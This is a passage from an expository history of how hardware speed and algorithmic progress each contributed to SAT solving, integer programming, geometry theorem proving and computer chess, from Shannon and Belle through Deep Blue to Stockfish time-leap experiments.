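Donald Knuth's textbook solvers, all written in the same style and without tricks for particular hardware, show the same pattern. Fichte and colleagues found that his version of the 1962 method solved 6 problems on the old machine and 4 on the new one, while his clause-learning solver went from 31 to 98. But when they first ran a program that simplified each problem, the 1962 method solved 4 on the old machine and 45 on the new one.

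The new machine was probably about 20 times as fast, so 900 seconds on it was equivalent to about five hours on the old one, yet Grasp solved only three more problems. This looks like an example of the combinatorial explosion, but there is reason to doubt this row.

Fichte and colleagues acknowledged several limits to their study. They chose problems that were neither impossible for the old computers nor trivial for the new ones, which excluded many of the enormous problems that modern solvers handle. They cautioned that other problems or solvers might give different results. They had no good explanation for MapleSat19's poor score on the old machine, though they suspected that its design was tuned to modern hardware. They also didn't check whether the solvers' answers were correct.

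That last omission mattered because some of the old solvers gave wrong answers that counted as successes. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) calls the experiment "bogus" for this reason. On one problem, zChaff answered within 0.1 seconds, without making any guesses, that the clauses could all be true, when they can't. Grasp made the same mistake. Biere and colleagues traced zChaff's errors to code that didn't work properly on 64-bit machines. They found nine contradictory results for the old solvers on the new machine, not counting problems that only zChaff had solved, and argue that correcting them makes the new solvers look much better.

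A wrong answer that takes a tenth of a second on one machine is also quick on any other, so errors like this would shrink the difference between Grasp's two scores. Grasp also beat zChaff on both machines, which is suspicious because Chaff usually did better than Grasp in the SAT Museum, where the old code had been repaired. The figures of 73 and 76 are therefore weak evidence about how speed affects search, and Knuth's solvers are better evidence.

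Biere and colleagues ran 24 solvers dating from 1992 to 2022 on a single type of machine, with 5,000 seconds for each problem, on six sets of competition problems. Newer solvers solved more problems on every set, including the oldest, from 2002. The improvement came in jumps, one after programs that simplify the problem before the search were introduced around 2005, and another after 2016. Several of the researchers compete in or organise these competitions, and they acknowledge that the result suits them. Their experiment doesn't measure hardware progress, so it can't show whether hardware or solvers improved more.

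*The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* cites the time-leap comparison by Fichte and colleagues as showing that algorithmic progress "dominates". They had concluded that there was no clear winner. The stronger claim may be right once the wrong answers are removed, but they hadn't shown it.

### The same comparison in integer programming

Integer programming has a longer record of such measurements. The task is to find whole numbers that make a total as large or small as possible within certain limits, for example, to assign crews to flights at the lowest cost. A solver first ignores the whole-number requirement, which makes the problem much easier. If the answer is 2.5 crews, the solver splits the problem into one case with at most 2 crews and another with at least 3. It skips any case that can't beat the best whole-number answer found so far. Like alpha–beta, this never discards the right answer.

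Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared the best commercial solvers from around 2001 with those from 2020. They found that hardware became about 20 times faster and the algorithms about 50 times faster, for a combined speed-up of about 1,000 times. The speed-up varied greatly between problems. On one problem, the old solver on an old computer searched 687,056 cases in 411 seconds, while the new solver on a new computer searched 915 in 0.03 seconds. On another, the number of cases fell only from 467,454 to 192,719, and the total speed-up was 57 times.

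The 50-fold figure covers only problems that both generations could solve. The old solvers all failed on 149 of the 240 problems in a standard set, even with 24 hours on the modern computer. The new solvers typically took a minute or two on these. Across all the problems tested, raising the time limit from two hours to 24 let the old solvers solve only 14 more.

Koch and colleagues do not include the unsolved problems in a single speed-up figure, because the result could be anything from 37 to 8,125 depending on the time limit and the penalty chosen for failure. They also acknowledge that companies had tuned the new solvers on these same problems, which makes the algorithms look better.

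Some much larger published estimates of these speedups deserve caution. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, repeats estimates that integer-programming software became 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015 and hardware 570,000 times faster between 1993 and 2015, and multiplies them to get about 450 billion. The hardware figure implies a doubling every 14 months for 22 years. Koch and colleagues ran real solvers on desktop processors and measured a 20-fold hardware gain over two decades, or a doubling about every four and a half years. The periods differ, but not by enough to explain the gap.

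### Gelernter's diagram

In 1959 Herbert Gelernter of IBM described a program that proved school geometry theorems on an IBM 704. Like the Logic Theorist, it worked backwards from the goal, but it also had a diagram, represented as coordinates for the points.

Suppose a program has to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle with AB = AC, and let M be the midpoint of BC. One way is to show that triangles ABM and ACM are congruent, and there are two ways to match them so that B corresponds to C. The first requires AB = AC and BM = CM, and the second requires AB = CM and BM = CA. If the diagram puts B at (−3, 0), C at (3, 0) and A at (0, 4), then AB is 5 and CM is 3, so the program can reject the second match without trying to prove it.

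This kind of pruning is unusually safe for a theorem prover. Anything that follows from the assumptions must be true in every diagram that satisfies them, so a goal that is false in the diagram has no proof, and the program can safely drop it, barring rounding errors. If a program has 20 possible goals at each step and the diagram rules out 18, a five-step search falls from 3.2 million paths to 32. Getting the same saving from hardware would take a computer 100,000 times faster.

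The harder part of geometry is that many proofs need a point or line that isn't in the problem statement. The diagram doesn't help with this, and there is no limit to the number of points a program could add.

### Geometry without a search

In 1978 the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published a method that avoids this difficulty by turning geometry into algebra. For example, to prove that an angle in a semicircle is a right angle, we can put the ends of the diameter at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and a third point at (x, y). The third point lies on the circle if x² + y² − 1 = 0. The lines from it to the ends of the diameter are perpendicular if (−1 − x)(1 − x) + y² = 0. Multiplying this out gives x² + y² − 1 = 0, the same equation we assumed, so the theorem is true.

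In harder problems, the program divides the conclusion by each assumption in turn to eliminate one coordinate after another. If the final remainder is zero, the theorem holds, apart from degenerate cases such as a triangle whose corners lie on one line. The method does not branch, but the polynomials can grow until they fill the computer's memory. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024), which describes a rival system called TongGeometry, also objects that the proofs offer little to a human reader.

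### Thirty Olympiad problems

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) returned to searching for traditional proofs. Its deduction engine applies geometric rules and does arithmetic on angles and lengths until it can find nothing new. If it hasn't proved the theorem by then, a neural language model trained on 100 million artificial problems suggests adding a point to the diagram, and the engine runs again. DeepMind reported that AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), compared with ten for Wu's method.

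Three months later Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, tried Wu's method again with different software and solved 15 of the 30 problems. They attempted only 26, because the software couldn't express the other four. A laptop solved 14 of the 15 within five seconds each. On the problems it failed, it ran out of memory (16 gigabytes) within five minutes, so a faster processor would not have helped.

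At 10,000 MIPS, five seconds is 50 billion instructions, which a 1 MIPS machine of the 1980s could have run in 14 hours. The calculations may not have fitted in its memory. If they would have, the hardware was good enough for decades before anyone noticed how many Olympiad problems Wu's method could solve.

Wu's method combined with AlphaGeometry's deduction engine, without the language model, solved 21 problems. That is about halfway between the averages for bronze medallists (19.3) and silver medallists (22.9) on the same problems, though Sinha and colleagues call the system a rival to a silver medallist. Gold medallists averaged 25.9.

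Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, then removed the neural network. They first added points at random, up to several thousand times for each problem, and reran a deduction engine after each attempt. This solved 25 problems. They also found a mistake in one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs, which reduced AlphaGeometry's score to 24.

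Their full system, HAGeo, chooses the points by rules of thumb. It calculates coordinates for the diagram, looks for coincidences such as three lines meeting at one point or a midpoint lying on a circle, and picks among these at random. HAGeo therefore uses a diagram to propose good steps, where Gelernter used one to reject bad steps. HAGeo solved 28 of the problems, and an IMO gold medallist checked the proofs.

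| Method | Solved out of 30 | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction engine alone | 15 | 64 processor cores |
| Wu's method (Sinha and colleagues) | 15 | laptop |
| Wu's method and deduction | 21 | laptop, 5 minutes a problem |
| AlphaGeometry | 24 | 64 cores and an A100 graphics processor |
| Random points and deduction | 25 | 64 cores |
| HAGeo | 28 | 64 cores |

The Wu scores come from Sinha and colleagues, and the others from Duan and colleagues. DeepMind's next version, AlphaGeometry2, uses several language models instead of one and solves all 30 problems. Those 30 are only a selection of the IMO's geometry problems. According to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025), the first AlphaGeometry solved 54% of all the IMO geometry problems since 2000, and AlphaGeometry2 solved 84%.

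DeepMind's hand-written rules for adding points solved only 18 problems. The rules were fixed patterns, such as adding a particular midpoint whenever two others were present, and ignored what the diagram showed. Their low score made heuristics seem like the weak part and a neural network seem necessary. Duan and colleagues also rewrote the deduction engine's rules and code, cutting its average time from 43 seconds to 1.75 on the same machine, a 24-fold speedup.

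Because 30 problems are too few to separate good systems, Duan and colleagues collected 409, most of them harder. With 2,048 attempts per problem, random points solved 204 and HAGeo solved 263. With four times as many attempts, random points solved 218 and HAGeo solved 287. Better heuristics added 59 problems at 2,048 attempts, while quadrupling the computing added 14 without them and 24 with them. AlphaGeometry solved 177, but Duan and colleagues limited the size of its search to suit their 64-core machine, so that is not its best possible score. On the 22 hardest problems, HAGeo solved two and the others solved none.

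HAGeo's success on the 30 problems still depended on fast hardware. It made up to 4,096 attempts at each problem, at 1.75 seconds per attempt. All 4,096 would take about two hours on one modern core, but more than two years on a 1 MIPS machine. A single run of the deduction engine, which is enough to solve half of the problems, would have taken the 1 MIPS machine about five hours.

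## How did deep search overtake chess knowledge?

Gelernter's diagram let a geometry program discard false goals without risk of losing a proof. Chess programmers wanted to discard bad moves with as little computation, but their rules for spotting them sometimes discarded the best move. Most early programs used such rules anyway, because searching every move looked hopeless. By the late 1970s the strongest programs searched every move, and in 1997 a machine built largely on that principle beat the world champion.

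### Shannon's two types

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, described two kinds of chess program in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), before anyone had a working one. Type A searches every legal move, while type B searches only selected moves. Shannon thought type A would be slow and weak. With about 30 legal moves in each position, looking three moves ahead for each side produces about a billion positions. Evaluating them would take more than 16 minutes a move, even at a microsecond each, which he called very optimistic.

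The weakness came partly from stopping every line at the same depth. If the last move in a line is White's queen capturing Black's, a simple count puts White a queen ahead, although Black is about to recapture. Shannon wanted programs to keep following forcing moves until the position was quiet, an idea now called quiescence search. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, cites a measurement in which a program with quiescence search matched one that searched four plies deeper without it. Quiescence search usually multiplies the number of positions searched by two to four, while four extra plies can multiply it by a thousand.

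Shannon based his case for selection on how people play. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud, and in one experiment a master looked at only 44 positions before choosing a move. Shannon proposed a function that would rate each move, with high marks for checks, captures and attacks, so that the program could ignore moves with low ratings. He recognized that this was risky, because some very strong moves look bad at first sight, such as those that leave a piece where the opponent can take it.

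But Shannon's estimate of 16 minutes didn't allow for alpha–beta pruning, which nobody had yet described. With perfect move ordering, pruning would have cut that to about a twentieth of a second. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon* gives this gap as one reason early programmers preferred type B.

### Programs of the 1950s and 1960s

The first program to play a whole game was a type A program that scientists at Los Alamos wrote in 1956 for a 6 × 6 version of chess. Their computer ran about 11,000 operations a second and had 600 words of memory. According to UC Irvine's course notes, *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997), the program searched four plies in 12 minutes and could beat weak players.

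Alex Bernstein's team at IBM wrote the first complete program for ordinary chess around 1957. It also searched four plies, which took eight minutes on an IBM 704, but it kept only the seven most plausible moves at each turn. The search therefore reached 7^4 = 2,401 end positions, or about five a second. According to History of Information, the program beat an inexperienced player.

At that rate, a four-ply search of all 35 moves in each position would have taken three and a half days without pruning. Alpha–beta with perfect move ordering would have examined only 2,449 end positions, almost exactly as many as Bernstein's program did. So a program that missed nothing within four plies might have run on the same machine in not much more than eight minutes, though imperfect move ordering would have slowed it down. McCarthy later recalled suggesting alpha–beta to Bernstein in 1956 and failing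 to convince him.

Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote their own chess program for the JOHNNIAC in the late 1950s. They wanted it to play the way human masters do, so it chose moves to serve goals such as keeping the king safe and controlling the centre. It also used a form of alpha–beta pruning, and their 1958 paper is one of the earliest descriptions of it. But the program never played well, although Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years.

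Ten years later the best program was Mac Hack VI, which Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT. It beat Dreyfus, played in human tournaments and earned a rating of about 1400, better than most casual players. In tournament games it considered up to 15 moves at each of the first two plies, nine at each of the next two and seven at the fifth. With perfect alpha–beta pruning, that leaves 1,079 end positions, compared with 44,099 for a full-width search to the same depth, a 41-fold saving that is enough to search about two plies deeper.

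Two plies was a lot in 1967. In exchange, the program never considered the moves its rules left out, and a faster computer wouldn't change that. If the rules keep the best move 95% of the time, the program will fail to consider the best move about twice in a 40-move game, however deeply it searches the others.

### Slate and Atkin give up selection

The program that changed most people's minds was Chess, from Northwestern University. Two engineering students, Larry Atkin and Keith Gorlen, started it in their spare time in 1968, and David Slate, a physics graduate student, joined them the next year. The program, which searched selectively, won the first three North American computer championships, from 1970 to 1972.

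The Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)* quotes a later account in which Slate and Atkin compared Chess 3.6 to a dinosaur and expected it to collapse soon in a series of humiliating blunders. The program used one crude formula both to score the final positions and to choose which moves to search, so a misjudgment could make it skip the right move as well as score a position wrongly. Slate and Atkin put its strength at low class C, a rating a little over 1400.

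In 1973, after a suggestion from their Northwestern colleague Peter Frey, they rewrote the program from scratch. They "dumped selective searching" and had the program search every move, a method they called "ostensibly" more primitive. The new program was no slower, because the old one had spent about as long deciding which moves deserved a search as the new one needed to search them all. Searching every move also guaranteed that the program would not miss a short tactical threat because a rule had thrown out the move.

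Chess 4.0 won that year's championship within months, with little testing. Wall (2020) reports in *CHESS x.x Chess Program* that in January 1974 it scored 4.5 out of 6 in a tournament with 50 people, a performance rating of 1736. This was about 300 points above the old program, on the same kind of university computer. However, six games is a small sample, and Slate and Atkin had changed much more than the search. Chess 4.0 also lost to a selective program, Chaos, at the first world computer championship later that year.

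The later versions added two techniques that nearly every chess program has used since. One is iterative deepening, in which the program searches one ply, then starts again and searches two, then three, and so on until its time runs out. If each ply takes six times as long as the last, all the earlier searches together add only about 20% to the time of the final one. The program always has a move ready, and it can start each search with the best move from the previous one, which makes alpha–beta more efficient.

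The other is the hash table, or transposition table, which stores the score and best move for positions the program has already analysed. If White and Black each make three moves that don't interfere with one another, they can reach the same position in up to 36 orders, so one entry can save up to 35 repeat analyses. Mac Hack already had such a table. Chess 4.x combined it with iterative deepening, so the best moves from each round were stored in memory for the next.

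In 1976, Slate and Atkin moved the same version of the program to a much faster computer, a Control Data Cyber, which isolated the effect of hardware. Frey reports the results in *CHESS 4.5*. In July the program entered the class B section of a California tournament and won all five of its games against opponents rated from 1693 to 1784. This surprised Slate and Atkin, who had considered it a class C player. The following February it won the Minnesota Open against still stronger opponents.

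### What one more ply is worth

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories took the idea further with Belle, a machine with special circuits for generating moves, scoring positions and storing them in a table. Belle examined about 5,000 positions a second in 1978 and 160,000 by 1980, a 32-fold gain that let it search about two plies deeper. In 1982, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, the $17,000 machine beat Cray Blitz, a program running on a $10 million supercomputer.

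Thompson measured how much search depth matters by matching two copies of Belle that were identical except that one searched a ply deeper. They played 20 games at each depth from three plies to eight, and the extra ply added an average of 246 rating points. In a second experiment, versions searching from four to nine plies all played each other, 300 games in total, and the average gain was 217 points a ply.

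The first figure fitted a rule of thumb from Monroe Newborn, who organised the computer championships, that doubling a program's speed added 100 points. If each extra ply takes 5.5 times as long as the last, searching one ply deeper in the same time requires about two and a half doublings of speed, which gives 246 points. In the second experiment, the gains seemed to shrink after about six plies.

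Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, reviewed these experiments and later ones and concluded that none had enough games to measure the gain from deeper search reliably. If the deeper version scores 15 out of 20, its estimated lead is about 190 rating points, but by Heinz's formula the 95% range for its true score runs from 56% to 94%, a lead of 40 to nearly 480 points. He thought that detecting diminishing returns would take at least 1,000 games per match.

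So he played 17,150 games between copies of Fritz 6, a strong commercial program, at depths from 5 to 12 plies. Returns did diminish, because as both copies searched further, the deeper one won less often and drew more often, though it didn't lose more often. Thompson was probably right that deeper search helps, and roughly right about how much it helped at the depths he tried. But games between copies of one program may exaggerate how much depth matters against other opponents.

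Each extra ply of search added roughly 200 rating points, so anyone who could build faster hardware could make a program much stronger. A programmer could spend a year writing chess knowledge and gain less.

### The programs that tried to understand

Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion and electrical engineer, was among those who kept trying to write programs that understood chess. From the 1970s he worked on Pioneer, which looked for paths along which a piece could attack a target, then considered only the moves that helped or blocked the attack. Pioneer solved a few composed endgame puzzles with very small searches, but it never became able to play a complete game.

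David Wilkins's PARADISE, written at Stanford in the late 1970s, got further. It used about 200 rules to recognise patterns and propose plans, then searched tens or hundreds of positions to check that a plan worked. It found some winning combinations 19 plies deep. Even with perfect alpha–beta pruning, a full-width search to that depth has about 2.8 × 10^15 end positions, which would take a machine examining 100 million a second nearly eleven months.

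But PARADISE worked only in sharp middlegame positions where there was something to win, and most positions aren't like that. Shannon had already pointed out that a programmer has to spell out every limitation and special case of a pattern, which the reader of a chess book can infer from one or two examples. He expected a program based on recognising typical positions to be much more efficient if somebody did this work, but nobody finished it, for much the same reasons that Cyc stalled.

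Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, spent the 1970s at Carnegie Mellon working on ways to search less. His B* algorithm, published in 1979, gives each move an optimistic score and a pessimistic one. If move A is worth between 3 and 6 and move B between 1 and 2, the program can play A without working out its exact value, because A's worst case is better than B's best case. The difficulty is making each move's two scores reliable and still close enough together to show which move is better.

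In the 1980s Berliner built Hitech, which used special chips to examine well over 100,000 positions a second and became one of the strongest players of its day. It still used chess knowledge, with circuits for recognising patterns. His group also made Lotech, a version with less knowledge, and ran Thompson's experiment on both. Lotech gained 232 points for each extra ply and Hitech gained 195. Perhaps depth makes up for missing knowledge, so the program with less knowledge gains more from searching deeper. But with only 16 games a match, the difference could easily be chance.

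Chaos, one of the last strong selective programs, tied with the deeper-searching Belle at the 1980 world computer championship, then lost the playoff convincingly. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) calls this perhaps the best evidence to that date that deeper search more than compensates for an apparent lack of knowledge. One playoff is thin evidence for a general claim, but Marsland also reports that Cray Blitz began as a selective program and that its author abandoned that approach after getting a faster computer, because the time it saved was often not worth the risk. He adds that nearly every method respected AI researchers had proposed for chess had failed, while simple ideas, hard work and public competition had succeeded.

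### Deep Blue

Feng-hsiung Hsu, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, put a Belle-style move generator on a single chip. One of his original goals was to see what would happen if Belle were a thousand times faster. His machine Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988. He and Murray Campbell then moved to IBM, where the project became Deep Blue.

| Machine | Positions per second | Result |
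|---|---|---|
| Bernstein's program, about 1957 | 5 | beat a beginner |
| Chess 4.7, 1978 | 3,600 | won one game in a match with an International Master |
| Belle, 1983 | 160,000 | earned a US master rating |
| Deep Thought, 1988 | 700,000 | beat a grandmaster in a tournament |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 126 million | beat the world champion in a match |

The 1997 Deep Blue had 480 chess chips attached to 30 ordinary processors. In a 12-ply search, one processor handled the first four plies, all 30 shared the next four, and the chips did the last four and the quiescence search. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do a chip's work on one position. On that basis, he put the whole machine's sustained speed at about 8 million MIPS.

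Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that the machine's three-minute searches reached an average full-width depth of 12.2 plies. Thompson remembered roughly calculating in the early 1980s that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title.

With alpha–beta search, the 35,000-fold gain in speed from Chess 4.7 to Deep Blue should add about six plies. Chess 4.7 was rated somewhere above 2000, and Kasparov, whom Deep Blue beat, was rated about 2800, so those six plies and all the other improvements together added roughly 700 rating points. That is under 120 points a ply, about half of what Thompson measured at shallower depths.

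Deep Blue, though, added a selective search like Shannon's type B to the full-width search of type A. Campbell and colleagues wanted the full-width search as "insurance" against simple errors, and the selective search to follow forcing lines much further. They had learned the need for this when the chess master Mike Valvo beat Deep Thought in a correspondence match by seeing deeper. In the 1997 match, Deep Blue followed some forcing lines to about 40 plies. The extra searching reduced its full-width depth by around two plies.

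Deep Blue also used a lot of chess knowledge. Its evaluation function had more than 8,000 features, such as pins, trapped pieces, king safety and rooks on the seventh rank, each with an adjustable weight. Its chips computed the features in a fixed time, so adding one to the design didn't slow the search, whereas it would in an ordinary program.

Deep Blue's team emphasized chess knowledge because an earlier version had lost to Kasparov in February 1996. That version, with 216 chips and about 6,400 features, was level with him after four games, but he then found its weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu concluded that speed alone wasn't enough, and ranked chess knowledge first and speed second in designing the new chip. Campbell and colleagues spent the vast majority of their time between the matches on the evaluation function, and some of the new features dealt with specific mistakes from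 the 1996 games. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3.5–2.5.

The Computer History Museum instead argues that Deep Blue used mostly the same software techniques as programs from twenty years earlier and won mainly by being faster. That is hard to dispute over the two decades as a whole, since a 1978 processor running Deep Blue's 8,000 features could not have come close to its strength. The case for knowledge looks better between 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue's speed rose from 50–100 million positions a second to 126 million. That increase is worth half a ply at most, or perhaps 100 rating points by Thompson's more generous figures. But two matches of six games can't separate the effect of the extra speed from that of better knowledge or of Kasparov playing worse.

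### How the forecasts did

Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. McCarthy was more careful in his 1973 reply to Lighthill. He expected that programs would not reach master level until people could easily and flexibly put general patterns of pieces into them, and he refused to set a date for that. He had, however, bet £250 that a program would beat the chess master David Levy in a match by 1978, and wrote that he would be disappointed but not extremely surprised to lose.

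In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish International Master, bet McCarthy that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. By 1977 Papert, the AI researcher Donald Michie and the programmer Edward Kozdrowicki had joined McCarthy's side of the bet. In April that year Levy beat Chess 4.5 in a challenge game, and Frey noted how well Levy had exploited the program's inability to make long-range plans.

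Computers looked stronger in fast games. That September the next version played the grandmaster Michael Stean in London. Stean had five minutes for the whole game, and the computer took about five seconds a move. "This computer is a genius," Stean said at move 27, and he lost twelve moves later. But strong players blunder in fast games, and no machine beat a grandmaster under tournament conditions for another eleven years.

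Levy won his bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7 in a match. He lost one game, which University at Buffalo's *Chess and Informatics* counts as a computer's first win over a master. Careful play against a machine's known weaknesses kept working for years. In 1984 Levy beat Cray Blitz 4–0, although the program was about as strong as he was.

McCarthy lost his bet, and his prediction about how programs would reach master level was also wrong. Belle earned its master rating in 1983 with fast circuits and a simple evaluation function, without anything like the 50,000 patterns that Newell and Simon had thought a master-level program might need. Deep Blue's 8,000 features look more like what McCarthy had in mind, but they came long after programs had reached master level, and they were not easy to add or change because they were built into the chips.

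Other predictions were no better. Marsland recalls a 1984 panel that was asked when a computer would be the unassailed expert on chess. Newborn said five years. Two programmers, Tony Scherzer and Robert Hyatt, came closest by saying about the end of the century. Thompson thought it was bound to happen eventually, and Marsland himself said "never, or not until the limits on human skill are known".

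In 1973, long before Deep Blue, McCarthy objected that a newsletter printed the scores of games between chess programs as if the programs were human players whose thinking nobody could inspect. He wanted to know why a program had missed the right move and what kind of position it had faced, so that a later program could recognise that kind of position. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, he wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the century breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mostly very fast flies.

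The criticism is fair as a description of the field's priorities. Programmers had a rating scale, annual tournaments and cash prizes, all of which rewarded playing strength regardless of how a program achieved it. It is less fair to say that nothing came of computer chess, because Thompson's measurements of how much search depth adds to playing strength were the kind of experiment McCarthy had asked for, though they didn't show what he had hoped. In a later talk, McCarthy attributed the success of search in chess to alpha–beta, which leaves very few branches to follow at each move.

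## How well do modern chess programs play on old computers, and old ones on new?

Deep Blue examined 126 million positions a second on purpose-built chips when it beat Kasparov. A modern program can probably play as well examining a few hundred positions a second, with three minutes per move. The evidence comes from time-leap comparisons, which are easy to run in chess because testers can simulate a slow computer by limiting how many positions the program examines.

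### Stockfish on a 1994 desktop

In August 2020 Michael Hippke posted an experiment with Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the free program that has been at or near the top of the rankings for most of the past decade. Version 8 searches with alpha–beta and scores positions with a hand-written formula, so it is a direct descendant of programs like Chess 4.0. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, explains the method in enough detail to repeat it:

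1. Start from a known rating. Stockfish 8 has a rating of 3302 on a 2.4 GHz Athlon when it plays 40 moves in 15 minutes. That is 22.5 seconds a move, or about 17.5 million positions.
2. On a computer ten times as fast, allow 2.24 seconds a move, so that the program examines the same number of positions and a game takes 90 seconds of its time.
3. Play the program against a copy of itself with half the time, and turn the score into a rating difference.
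4. Halve the time again and repeat.
5. Find out when computers could examine that many positions.

In the 2020 version, Hippke ran 10,000 games and matched the results to computers by their MIPS. At about 68 MIPS, Stockfish fell to Kasparov's level, which Hippke put at 2850 Elo. A 100 MHz Intel 486 desktop ran at about 70 MIPS in 1994, three years before Deep Blue's win.

Hsu put Deep Blue at about 8 million MIPS, more than 100,000 times as much. Hippke's own estimate of the hardware overhang is smaller, at 100 to 1,000 times, because he compared Stockfish with the ordinary PC programs of the time, which took about ten more years to reach Kasparov's level. The overhang was also smaller on slower machines. At 8.5 MIPS, roughly the speed of a fast 386 from the late 1980s, Stockfish was rated 2219, not far above the best chess computers then on sale.

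### What each halving costs

The 2021 post gives the rating at every step. The table shows every second step, so each row has a quarter as many positions as the row above.

| Positions per move | Rating | Average loss per halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 4.4 million | 3268 | 17 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 32 |
| 273,000 | 3030 | 88 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 114 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 182 |
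| 4,300 | 1903 | 268 |

Newborn's old rule that doubling a computer's speed adds 100 rating points holds only in the middle of this range. At the top, doubling the speed adds hardly any points, and at the bottom it adds more than the difference between a good club player and a master.

Hippke also collected measurements of Stockfish 8 on real processors, which are better than MIPS figures because they include the effects of slow memory. A 386 from 1989 searched 1,000 positions a second, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 searched 6,200, and a Pentium III from 1999 searched 127,000. Hippke had first estimated that Stockfish would reach Kasparov's level on a home computer in 1994. Using these measurements, he changed the date to 1997, which he called closer to reality.

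The later date looks wrong. By the table, Stockfish needs about 82,000 positions a move to reach 2850. The 1995 Pentium searches 140,000 in 22.5 seconds and 1.1 million in three minutes, the average time per move in a tournament game. Even the 386 searches 180,000 in three minutes, enough for a rating of about 3000. A 1997 computer would need only about three seconds a move to reach 2850. Hippke seems to have compared the positions needed per *move* with the positions computers search per *second*. By his measurements, a 1989 desktop was fast enough to play at Kasparov's level, eight years before Deep Blue did.

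### How far to trust the curve

The 2020 experiment gave Stockfish one gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on a 486. This matters less than it seems to, because Stockfish uses memory mainly for its hash table, at about ten bytes a position, so a search of 82,000 positions fills less than a megabyte. Chess computers of the 1980s give an idea of how much too little memory slows a program. In 1987 Fidelity sold two versions of one machine, with 16 and 128 kilobytes for stored positions. The larger memory made it 20–60% faster in the middlegame, which is worth perhaps 30 to 75 rating points at these speeds, and three to six times faster in endings with only kings and pawns.

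Stockfish also played mostly against itself, which exaggerates differences. Stockfish 13 leads Stockfish 3 by 631 points when the two play each other, but by 379 on a list that tests many programs against one another. If Hippke's steps are inflated in the same way, Stockfish loses fewer points on slow machines than the table shows. The steps are noisy too, because he played only 100 games at some of them. One halving lowered the rating by 53 points and the next by 175.

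An independent test supports the curve's general level. In *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, Meloni (2021) ran more than 110,000 games with Stockfish 13. To tie the results to human ratings, he used Fruit, an older program rated 2830 on a Swedish list based partly on games against people. Stockfish needed fewer than 100,000 positions a move to beat Fruit, and fewer than 1,000 to beat a good club player.

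The most important objection for the history of AI is that a 386 could have run Stockfish 8, but programmers in 1989 couldn't have tuned its evaluation function on that machine. Stockfish's developers test changes by playing thousands of quick games. Ten thousand one-minute games take a week on one modern processor core, and a machine a thousand times slower would need 19 years to examine the same positions. Hippke didn't measure how much of the program's strength comes from tuning.

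### Old programs on new computers

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) began the reverse experiment by playing Rebel 6, one of the best programs of the 1990s, against Stockfish 14 on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. This shows that the gap is large but gives no way to measure it.

Hippke then tried two programs closer in age, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. A good home processor of 2021 ran Stockfish about eight times as fast as one from 2013. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13, so eight years of better hardware weren't enough. The eightfold speed-up gained it 189 points, which is half of the 379-point gap or 30% of the 631-point gap. Hippke concluded that hardware explains 30–50% of the progress and software the rest.

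Counting doublings of computing gives a similar answer without using ratings. The older program on the older processor would need 8 × 32 = 256 times as much computing to match the newer program on the newer one. That is eight doublings, of which hardware supplied three, or 38%.

Hippke played only fast games, of 30 seconds or less, and assumed that longer ones would give the same split. The numbers also don't fit together well, because if three doublings close half the gap, the last two have to close the other half, although each doubling normally gains less than the one before.

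Smaller tests point the same way. Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, set out to answer a grandmaster who thought that all the progress of the past decade came from hardware. He ran the newest version of Komodo, a leading program, on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, from 2006, on a desktop about 50 times as fast. The phone won 5–1 without losing a game, though six games is a very small sample and Silver published the result on the site of a company that sells Komodo. In November 2025 a computer-chess enthusiast gave a version of Stockfish about 15 years old two hours for a game and Stockfish 17.1 one minute. The newer program also won.

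*The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) attributes much more to hardware. Across chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, it finds that computing power explains 49–94% of the improvement. It also finds that steady gains need exponentially growing computing power, which is consistent with the chess curves. The historical record can't easily separate the two causes, because better programs and faster computers arrived together. Hippke's method separates them by changing one and holding the other fixed.

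### Did the programs just adapt to bigger computers?

Rebel's programmer never had a computer like the one that ran the 1,000 games, so the match may have been unfair. Stockfish's developers chose their methods for modern processors, and methods that pay off at a million positions a move may be useless at a thousand. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wanted to know how much of the apparent progress in software was adaptation of this kind. He cared because the answer bears on how quickly AI might improve if AI systems took over the research. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered up to $10,000 for a convincing answer and proposed two matches:

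- The old program runs on its own hardware. How *little* computing does the new program need to beat it?
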